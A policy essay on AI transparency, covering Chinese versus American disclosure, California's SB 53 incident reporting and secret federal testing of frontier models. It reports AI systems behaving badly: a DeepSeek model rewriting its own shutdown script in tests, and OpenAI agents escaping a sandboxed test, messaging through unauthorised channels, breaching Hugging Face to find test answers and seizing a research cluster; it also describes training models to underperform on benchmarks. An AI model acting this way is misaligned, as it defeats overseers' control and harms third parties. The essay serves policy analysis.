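Chinese openness also has gaps. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company zero on disclosure of how it acquires training data. DIGITIMES, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that DeepSeek had also evaluated its systems for frontier risks without releasing details. It quoted Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, who contrasted this with the risk reports that OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish.

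| Information | Leading American developers | Leading Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Mostly secret | Often public, by choice |
| Training methods | Mostly secret | Partly public, by choice |
| Catastrophic risk assessments | Summaries public, now partly by law | Mostly unpublished |
| Flaws in their own software | Voluntary reporting | Compulsory report to the state within two days |

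American law makes developers publish information about the dangers of their models, while Chinese developers voluntarily publish more than American developers do about how to build models. This undermines the idea that information flows only from the United States to China, although it doesn't prove that the United States gains more overall. American developers are ahead, so they probably learn less from a Chinese technical report than Chinese developers would from an equally detailed American one.

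DeepSeek has begun to publish more about risk. On December 3, 2026 it released a 12-page summary of its risk policy, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains how the company will decide whether to release weights. It tests each candidate without the safeguards that run on its own servers, because people who download the weights don't get those safeguards. It then assigns the model to a tier in each area of risk:

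- L1 models are less capable than the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek can release them after the usual safety assessment.
- L2 models match or exceed that model but fall short of the best closed ones. They need further analysis, strict safeguards and approval from an ethics committee.
- L3 models match or exceed the best closed models. DeepSeek will release their weights only if tests show a sufficient margin below its danger limits.

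The policy could make DeepSeek less open as its models improve. It may also not be entirely voluntary. The company says the policy addresses "systemic risk", the term used in the EU AI Act, which also covers Chinese models sold in Europe. If the EU's rules did influence the policy, a democracy's disclosure law has drawn information out of China, the reverse of what critics fear.

On October 16 the Chinese government also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and simplifies licensing for other open-source exports. But the draft would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine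 and PV for export controls* (2026). The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that officials had earlier discussed limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models.

Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against security. Open models have brought Chinese companies users, investors and talent, and a chip shortage makes it hard for them to serve every customer themselves. If those incentives faded and Chinese developers stopped publishing, the argument that openness runs only one way would become much stronger.

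### What a democracy gets back

The one-way argument includes what a rival learns from disclosure but omits what the publishing country gains. Outsiders can find mistakes that a developer missed or preferred not to mention. In November 2026, the AI safety evaluator Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model that tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that this happened 40 percent of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12 percent with them. DeepSeek published its risk policy about a week later. The test may not have prompted the policy, but the policy refers to danger categories from a framework that Concordia helped write.

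China's handling of software flaws shows a drawback of secrecy. Its national computer emergency team published fewer flaws after the 2021 rule took effect, and in 2022 it almost stopped publishing flaws in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. Cary and Del Rosso think the team was probably waiting for the flaws to be fixed. Delaying publication keeps the details from attackers but also leaves Chinese factories without a warning.

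Disclosure may also help a country's companies win the trust of customers and allies. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked DeepSeek's app or banned it from government devices over its handling of data, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. DeepSeek's open weights did not prevent this, since they don't show what the company does with users' messages. Customers need information about the risks they face, which may differ from what engineers want to read. The case for openness is broader in research. Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told Congress that the right response to DeepSeek was to support open research in the public interest.

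Public consent also depends on disclosure. People who never use a frontier model may still suffer if it helps someone attack a hospital, and voters cannot decide how much of that risk to accept if only companies and officials know about it. The Chinese government doesn't depend on voters' consent in this way. A democracy that copied China's secrecy would protect some technical knowledge but give up part of its system of government.

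Critics can accept all of this and reply that none of it requires technical detail. Concordia needed access to a model and voters need the success rate, and both can be provided without revealing the recipe for training the model or the wording that defeats the safeguard. This reply is mostly right, but correcting errors can require technical detail. A researcher who doubts the success rate needs to know which tools the model had and how well the simulated network was defended, and some of those details could help an attacker. The reply also supports having narrow disclosure laws, roughly like California's, rather than none.

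### Whether disclosure should depend on what rivals disclose

A democracy could make its developers publish only as much as rival countries require of theirs. Arms control agreements often depend on this kind of reciprocity. Each government accepts a limit because the other does, and may withdraw if the other cheats.

A disclosure law is a poor fit for a reciprocity condition because the government owes disclosure to its own citizens. A hospital in California needs to know whether a model can break into its network, regardless of what the Chinese government publishes. If disclosure depended on reciprocity, the Chinese government could cut off the hospital's information by keeping its own developers quiet.

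The threat to stop publishing would also give China little reason to open up. China loses little if the American risk summaries are of little use to its intelligence services, and the United States can remove any very useful passages without waiting for an agreement. A rule that matched Chinese practice rather than Chinese law might also require American companies to publish their model weights, which is not what critics of disclosure want.

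Reciprocity makes more sense for information that a government or company would otherwise keep from its rivals. Kolt and colleagues propose it for reports shared between rival companies, and governments could apply it to warnings about serious incidents. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne. If one government stopped sending warnings, the other could withhold its own without depriving the public of information.

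## Confidential reporting of AI incidents

Governments can warn each other about AI incidents only if developers tell them what happened. SB 53 gave California a confidential channel for such reports in January 2026. That July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into another company's systems, and the state concluded that the law did not require a report.

### How a report moves through California's channel

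A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 doesn't define discovery, although an engineer may notice strange behavior weeks before anyone at the company understands it. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the reporting form must cover only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later.

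Reports of imminent danger are due within 24 hours and can go to any suitable authority, so the police could learn of the most urgent incidents before the Office of Emergency Services does. The law's exemption from public records requests covers incident reports submitted to the office, so a city police department would need other grounds to withhold its copy.

The office receives reports through an online portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* lists under the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. The public can also use the portal, so the victim of an incident could report it even if the developer did not. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

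The office and the Attorney General may forward a report to the rest of government but do not have to. Before forwarding one, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators may receive a version with trade secrets removed. The law's list of recipients leaves out the victim, other AI developers, and the hospitals or power companies that might be attacked next.

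Starting in 2027, the office will send the legislature and governor an anonymized yearly summary, but it may add little. If developers report only two incidents in a year, the office will have to leave out almost everything to keep readers from guessing which companies were involved.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off and in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents found a way out, shared what they learned through channels OpenAI had not authorized, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never planned to release.

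| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service | OpenAI's security staff, who do not yet see the wider problem |
| July 10–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent | The public, but not whose agent it was |
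| July 19–21 | OpenAI investigates an alert and finds the connection | Hugging Face, then the public on July 21 |
| July 28 | OpenAI describes misuse of accounts on four other services | The public; OpenAI says it is notifying the services' owners |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a full technical report | The public |

Hugging Face had also reported the attack to local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

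If SB 53 had applied and OpenAI had discovered the incident on July 20, its report would have been due on August 4. OpenAI told the public two weeks before that deadline, and its August report contained far more than the state's form covers. But a report in late May would have been more valuable, because the agents did not break into Hugging Face until six weeks later.

### Why no law clearly required a report

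SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three require actual harm, from a single bodily injury to more than $1 billion in damage. The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have been deceptive, but may instead have just used every available means to solve the task. They think the second condition is arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill and did not expect an attack on a real company. They find the third condition hardest to satisfy, because the damage was far from catastrophic.

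California took a similar view. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold. New York and Illinois use the same definition, but their laws were not yet in force.

The state's conclusion is defensible but not obviously right. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" for the world. That description suggests the risk of something much worse had increased. Still, a developer has little reason to adopt the broader reading when the narrower one lets it avoid filing a report.

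Arnold and Llerena also see a deeper problem with the fourth category. The developer has to report only if a model was deceptive, but officials may need an investigation to find that out, and the report is supposed to produce that information.

### What OpenAI and state officials proposed afterwards

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

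That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the same agents later gaining full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, because the cluster belonged to OpenAI rather than a third party. Yet a regulator would want to know about an agent that can take over its developer's computers. OpenAI did propose stronger protection against such breaches, but that is different from reporting to the state when the protection fails.

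Arnold and Llerena would go further. They want developers to report stolen models and losses of control even if nobody is hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. A developer busy containing an incident could send a brief notice first and the details later. They also want regulators to have the power to refine the rules and investigate, because a developer cannot explain in four short answers how an agent escaped or how long the company took to notice.

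State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, reviving that bill's idea of a "kill switch" for shutting down a model (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act would create a federal channel for reporting AI incidents.

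Other officials tried to get answers without a reporting law. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, issued subpoenas and then sued on November 16, relying on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

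### The case for keeping reports confidential

People are more candid when an admission will not immediately be used against them. According to the complaint, for example, the figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and other developers may conclude that they should tell the Attorney General's office as little as possible. SB 53 does not reassure them, because it keeps incident reports from the public but does not stop the state from using them in a lawsuit.

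Confidentiality also makes early reports easier to write. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the breach mainly as a security incident. As it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company later concluded that the models' own misaligned behavior had driven the breach. A company that expects news coverage of every mistake in its early reports will prefer to wait until it is certain, and by then a warning may be useless.

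Finally, confidentiality keeps attackers from learning about unrepaired weaknesses, though this argument supports only delaying disclosure. OpenAI's agents had found a previously unknown flaw in a supplier's software that other companies also used. OpenAI told the supplier about the flaw, and it published the full technical account about five weeks after its first announcement.

### Aviation, banking and cybersecurity

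Confidentiality removes one deterrent to reporting but provides no incentive to report. Three older American systems provide one in different ways.

**Aviation offers limited immunity.** In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake and told their company, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report their errors. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports.

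A pilot who reports to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must not have broken the rules in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes do not qualify. NASA anonymizes the reports, publishes them in a database and issues safety alerts. It has received more than two million reports.

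This approach would suit AI near misses, such as the behavior one OpenAI team noticed in May. It might also help developers learn from one another, since Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. However, legislators would have to decide whom to protect, because immunity for a company could excuse it for running a dangerous test carelessly, while immunity for an engineer who reports a mistake does the public little harm.

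**Bank supervision is compulsory and confidential.** Federal examiners can read a bank's internal records without the bank's consent. In return, the examiners' findings stay confidential, and the bank may not publish them without permission. FOIA has a separate exemption for these records, Exemption 8. Banks can give examiners legally privileged documents without losing the privilege in later lawsuits, which removes a common excuse for refusing. Since 2022, banks have had to notify their regulator of serious computer incidents within 36 hours.

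An AI regulator with similar powers would not depend on a developer's view of what counts as deception. It could have asked OpenAI in June why agents were reaching the internet. But the banking system needs thousands of examiners, many of whom know their banks well, and no American AI regulator has a comparable staff.

**Cybersecurity law protects companies that voluntarily share threat information.** The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share technical information about threats with each other and the government. If they follow its rules, they aren't liable for the sharing itself, and competitors can exchange warnings without breaking antitrust law. The information is exempt from FOIA and state public records laws, and regulators may not use it to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities.

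The Act protects descriptions of software flaws and methods of attack, so it would cover much of what OpenAI told its supplier. It may not protect a company's explanation of why its own model cheated on a test, because it was not written for that purpose. It also does not require anyone to report.

### GOLD EAGLE and the 2015 Act's expiry date

The White House announced GOLD EAGLE on July 14, 2026, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. This clearinghouse brings together several federal agencies and AI companies to find and fix software vulnerabilities with frontier models. If a model finds a flaw in a widely used program, a clearinghouse can coordinate the repair and warn other users, which a single developer may struggle to do.

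GOLD EAGLE relies on the 2015 Act to protect companies that share information. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), filed in court on September 1, the Act will expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renews it. The House had already approved an extension in its defense bill, and the Senate had approved a temporary funding bill that would extend important cybersecurity powers. A senior administration official had said that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

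Congress had let the Act lapse before, from October 1 to November 12, 2025. A lapse does not remove protection from information that companies have already shared, but their lawyers may advise against sharing more. An AI company deciding whether to report a flaw needs to know that the protection will still exist next month, which is difficult when Congress extends the Act for only short periods.

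Outsiders also know little about how the clearinghouse works. Protect Democracy asked for its legal basis and the names of participating companies but had received no records by September 1. The flaws may need to stay secret temporarily, but the argument for hiding the program's legal basis is much weaker.

### Missing reports, unread files and friendly regulators

Confidentiality cannot help if the developer decides there is nothing to report. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its AI designs. CryptoSlate, citing the New York Times, reports that executives told staff but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but counterintelligence officers would have been better placed to judge. SB 53 would probably not require OpenAI to report the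 same theft today, because the hacker did not take model weights and nobody was hurt.

A report can also reach the government without influencing any decision. Arnold and Llerena worry that reports will stay in a state agency with limited authority, and find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments. In November 2026, more than ten months after California's law took effect, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues still listed how the state sorts incident reports by urgency as a design choice to be made. The Office of Emergency Services has long experience with wildfires and earthquakes, but reading a report about deceptive agents requires different expertise.

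Even expert readers of confidential reports can fail to act on them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve published this figure only afterwards, in a review that criticized its own supervisors for acting too slowly. Until then, neither depositors nor anyone who might have pressed the supervisors to enforce the warnings could have known about them.

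Confidentiality makes it harder to tell whether a regulator is slow because it is cautious, overworked or too close to the companies. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco until the day the bank failed. Such directors do not take part in supervision, so his seat does not prove improper influence, but it made people suspicious. The pool of AI experts is very small. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, while an adviser has joined OpenAI. The state needs to hire people who understand frontier models, and many of them will have worked for developers or hope to do so. Independent audits of how the office handles its files would be a more realistic safeguard than a ban on moves between the state and developers.

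### Theft of the collected reports

Opponents of SB 53 warned that foreign adversaries would want the state's files. Past breaches of federal systems show that the concern is realistic:

| Period | Target | What the intruders reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Office of Personnel Management | Background investigation records on 21.5 million people |
| 2016 | Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system | Companies' unpublished financial results, which traders used to make at least $4.1 million |
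| 2023–2025 | Email at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator | Sensitive information about the condition of banks |
| January 2024 | CISA's chemical security system | Possibly chemical plants' vulnerability assessments and security plans, though the agency found no evidence of copying |

The last three are the closest comparisons, because companies had given the government much of that information in confidence. After the bank regulator disclosed its breach in 2025, some large banks reportedly limited what they sent it electronically. A theft can therefore expose old reports and also make companies less willing to file new ones.

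These cases don't show how likely a theft from California's office is, because a list of breaches leaves out the systems that nobody broke into. But even a small yearly risk grows the longer a report is kept. If there were a 5 percent chance of theft each year, a report kept for five years would have a 23 percent chance of being stolen (1 − 0.95^5). Deleting it after one year would reduce that to 5 percent.

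California's four-part form limits the damage from a theft, because a thief would learn little from a date and a short statement. The fuller reports that Arnold and Llerena want would be more useful to officials, but also to spies. Investigators could get this detail with less risk by reading the logs at the developer's office, as Illinois auditors may have to. California could also protect all incident reports equally. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to guard reports related to internal use against unauthorized access, but it doesn't require this for reports of incidents involving a model that is already on sale.

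## Secret federal testing of frontier models

California keeps developers' incident reports confidential, but its rules for filing them are public. The federal government tests frontier models, including unreleased ones. Since the summer of 2026, it has kept both the rules and the tests of its newest testing program secret.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies, including the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, 60 days to create a system for examining models before release. In the text that the White House published, the system has four parts:

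1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a standard way of measuring how well AI models can hack. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets that threshold. The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
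4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer for it. The order covers only hacking. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and section 3(c) states that the order does not authorize a licensing requirement. Developers may still feel pressure to take part, because the Commerce Department used export controls ten days after the signing to make Anthropic suspend two models.

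The word "classified" appears only once in the order, to describe the benchmarking process. The paragraph on the voluntary framework requires confidentiality for the models that developers hand over, but doesn't mention classifying the framework. Protect Democracy argues that the president therefore did not intend to classify it. This is the natural reading, although the order doesn't forbid officials from classifying the framework under the ordinary rules.

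It is less clear who decides what developers are told. The agencies must share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets that phrase as the decision on whether a model is covered. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, interprets it as the decision to share an assessment in a June 26 letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). If Budd is right, the NSA's director can decide whether a company sees the government's findings about its own model.

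### How many government tests the public had seen

The Commerce Department already tested frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes that story, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials. The instruction came amid concern that criminals could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue testing internally.

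The pause stopped fewer reports than it might seem. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). At least three became public in the nine months before the pause:

- NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025;
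- NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, on a November 2025 model from Moonshot AI;
- an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from May 2026.

Even if CAISI had published three times as many reports, the public would have seen less than a quarter of its work. Those listed above all cover Chinese models whose weights anyone could download. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. The government had therefore kept much of its testing private before June, and the pause mainly threatened its reports on foreign models.

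Public assessments did not stop completely. In July CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on Moonshot's newest model. The administration may have made an exception because the model was Chinese or because the British institute was involved, but it has not explained the decision publicly.

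### A framework that only some companies have read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 several large technology companies reviewed the framework at a meeting in Washington, but Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to make it public.

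At that point the government did not present the framework as classified. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Protect Democracy quotes a White House official telling Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

People briefed on the White House meetings described some of the contents to Axios, and Protect Democracy repeated their account in court. It is secondhand, but it gives the most detailed picture available. The framework reportedly:

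- covers closed models with advanced abilities that could pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition;
- restricts the developer's own employees from using the model during the 30-day review;
- requires a high-security environment and a log of everyone who uses the model;
- divides the review among officials from several parts of the administration.

The restriction on employees could reduce the risk of theft but also delay safety work. A developer that discovered a flaw on the third day might have to wait several weeks to fix it, unless the framework makes an exception.

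The framework also leaves out open-weight models, and there are practical reasons to leave them out. A Chinese developer is unlikely to volunteer for a review led by the NSA, and the government can test a published model without permission. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 this way on rented chips, according to NIST. But nobody can withdraw weights once people have downloaded them, so testing before release matters more for an open model than a closed one. On this account, the framework would not cover an American company planning to publish dangerous weights.

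The government had started similar reviews before it finished the framework. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the July 9 launch of GPT-5.6, and that Google gave it early access to a cybersecurity model later that month. Those cases may have helped officials write workable rules, but they also mean the government was influencing releases while the rules were still a draft.

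### The lawsuit over the framework

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the framework's text, the companies involved and the legal authority for the program. It also requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

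The nonprofit had received no records when it sued on September 1, and it asked a judge to order a response by the end of the month. Speed was important because the value of the records "is measured in weeks", according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). Congress was then deciding whether to renew the 2015 law that GOLD EAGLE relies on, and new models were going through the review.

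In mid-September, 132 pages arrived from the White House science office. Marcus found that they disclosed almost nothing except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

In a status report filed jointly with the government on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request. It now sought the framework, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four agencies that it would withhold every page it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of records that came with the reply:

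| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information. The refusal did not necessarily break the agreement, because the government can usually still claim exemptions after agreeing to process records.

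The government's Exemption 1 claim is hard to reconcile with the official's August description of the framework, because the exemption applies only to properly classified information. The official may have been mistaken, or the government may have classified the document later. It is also possible that only part of the document is classified, such as a passage containing the threshold. In that case the government would need other grounds for withholding the rest, and it maintains that it cannot reasonably separate any part for release.

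The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for its Exemption 3 claim. That law protects threat information that companies share, so it seems a poor fit for rules that officials wrote themselves.

Exemption 5 covers the government's internal deliberations, legal advice and presidential communications. It applies more easily to a draft order that includes discussion with government lawyers than to a finished framework, particularly if officials showed that text to companies. A claim of presidential communications privilege might still succeed for the framework.

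Exemption 4 probably gives the government its best argument for withholding the partners' names. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists, which companies normally keep private. That argument wouldn't justify withholding the general criteria for choosing partners.

In the list of withheld records, the messages about trusted partners begin on June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were identifying partners before they had final rules. The only record the government offered on its legal authority is the draft executive order. The list includes no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had specifically asked for them.

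Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and none appears to have become public by early December. The framework therefore remained secret four months after the agencies finished it.

### Why the government might keep its tests secret

The government's letter warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" but gave little public explanation. There is still a good case for keeping much of the testing secret.

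A developer that had the test questions could train its model on them, and the score would no longer measure how well the model handles unfamiliar problems. The developer could also aim for a low score to avoid a review. Suppose the benchmark contains ten simulated networks and a model is covered if it breaks into at least six. A developer whose model broke into seven could train it to fail on two of them, which would lower its score to five without making it any less dangerous to a real hospital.

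The NSA's questions might also reveal the agency's own work. A realistic test could include an unrepaired software flaw or a method the agency uses against foreign networks. Publishing such a question would help attackers exploit the flaw or help foreign governments defend against the method.

A published threshold would help a developer that wanted to keep its model just below it. Attackers would also learn how capable a model could be before the government arranged early access for defenders, and a foreign intelligence service could look for models near that limit. These concerns are serious, but the threshold is less useful to someone who doesn't have the test questions. A developer that knows the threshold is six out of ten but hasn't seen the test can only estimate its model's score.

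The framework also lets participating developers learn roughly where the threshold is. For example, a company might rate its models from 0 to 100 on its own hacking test and ask the government about models that scored 40 and 80. If only the stronger model is covered, the threshold probably corresponds to a score between 40 and 80. Asking about a third model that scored 60 would halve that range. The company's test won't exactly match the government's benchmark, and the government can change that benchmark, but a large developer with many models could still learn more than the public or a small competitor.

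Results on unreleased models may need protection too, partly so that developers will volunteer for testing. *New AI Executive Order*, a guide by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls the protections critical for developers who worry that their models could spread further, including through public disclosure requests.

Publishing the names of trusted partners raises a similar problem. A company with early access to a model that is very good at hacking would be an attractive target for thieves, and disclosure would help them find it.

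### Objections from Congress, researchers and smaller developers

Budd accepts much of the government's case. In his letter, he praises the NSA's expertise and warns that adversaries might steal American technology. He asks the administration to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that public findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

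CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro supports that argument. It placed the model about eight months behind the best American ones. CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to check that it was running the model correctly. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the model did worse on private tests than DeepSeek's technical report suggested. DeepSeek could not have prepared its model for questions it had never seen, and a company choosing a model could use the finding without seeing them either.

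Representative Ro Khanna of California objected to a narrower omission in an August 13 letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). Khanna, the senior Democrat on the committee, which studies competition with China, cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and asked why officials had blocked CAISI's reports. In its own AI plan, the administration had told CAISI to study this and publish evaluations "as appropriate".

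The letter also cites the July assessment of Kimi K3, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. CAISI had published this finding about hacking while reportedly withholding findings about censorship. The concern about helping attackers would suggest doing the opposite, since a criminal gains nothing from learning that a chatbot repeats the Chinese government's views.

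The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned about the NSA's role. The agency's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, without outside technical experts to catch mistakes. The federation suggests having government-funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments, while the agencies would still make the final decision. The centers' staff already work on classified projects and do not depend on AI developers for money.

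This could improve the tests without publishing them, though it would take some time and money. But these centers depend on government sponsors, and the federation wants the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, to designate them, so they would be less independent of the agency whose work they checked than of AI companies. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners so that a company can tell whether it qualifies.

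Smaller developers have reason to object because the largest companies have seen rules that could affect smaller ones too. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Even so, a company that has read the document can better plan for a 30-day review, and better judge which security measures it would need, than a startup that wasn't invited.

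In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked Trump to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They said the government must share "the parameters of the process" for reviewing frontier models, according to Semafor. Officials could publish the framework without releasing the classified benchmark.

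Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) raises a concern about favoritism, arguing that the administration has used regulation to set companies against each other and has retaliated against AI companies that refused certain uses of their technology. Secret criteria make it hard for a rejected company to show that officials treated it unfairly, though secrecy alone does not prove that they did.

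### Which reasons cover the questions, the results and the rules

The government's reasons for secrecy apply very differently to the test questions, the results and the rules.

| | Best reason for secrecy | What the government could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Developers could train on them, and they may reveal unrepaired flaws or NSA methods | The general subjects, the scoring method and harmless old questions |
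| Results | They may expose weaknesses or a developer's unreleased work | Scores for released models, and other findings after repairs |
| Rules | They may include the threshold or describe how the government protects models | Who decides, how long reviews last, how to become a partner and the legal authority |

The government should normally keep the questions secret for as long as it uses them. Secrecy also makes published results more trustworthy, because developers can't prepare for the test. However, outsiders can't check whether secret questions are any good, so the federation's proposal for separate assessors is useful.

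The government should decide case by case which test results to publish and when. Publishing a general score for a Chinese model that is already available carries little risk and may help American companies choose a safer product. For an unreleased American model, the government could wait until the release and leave out any flaws the developer has not fixed.

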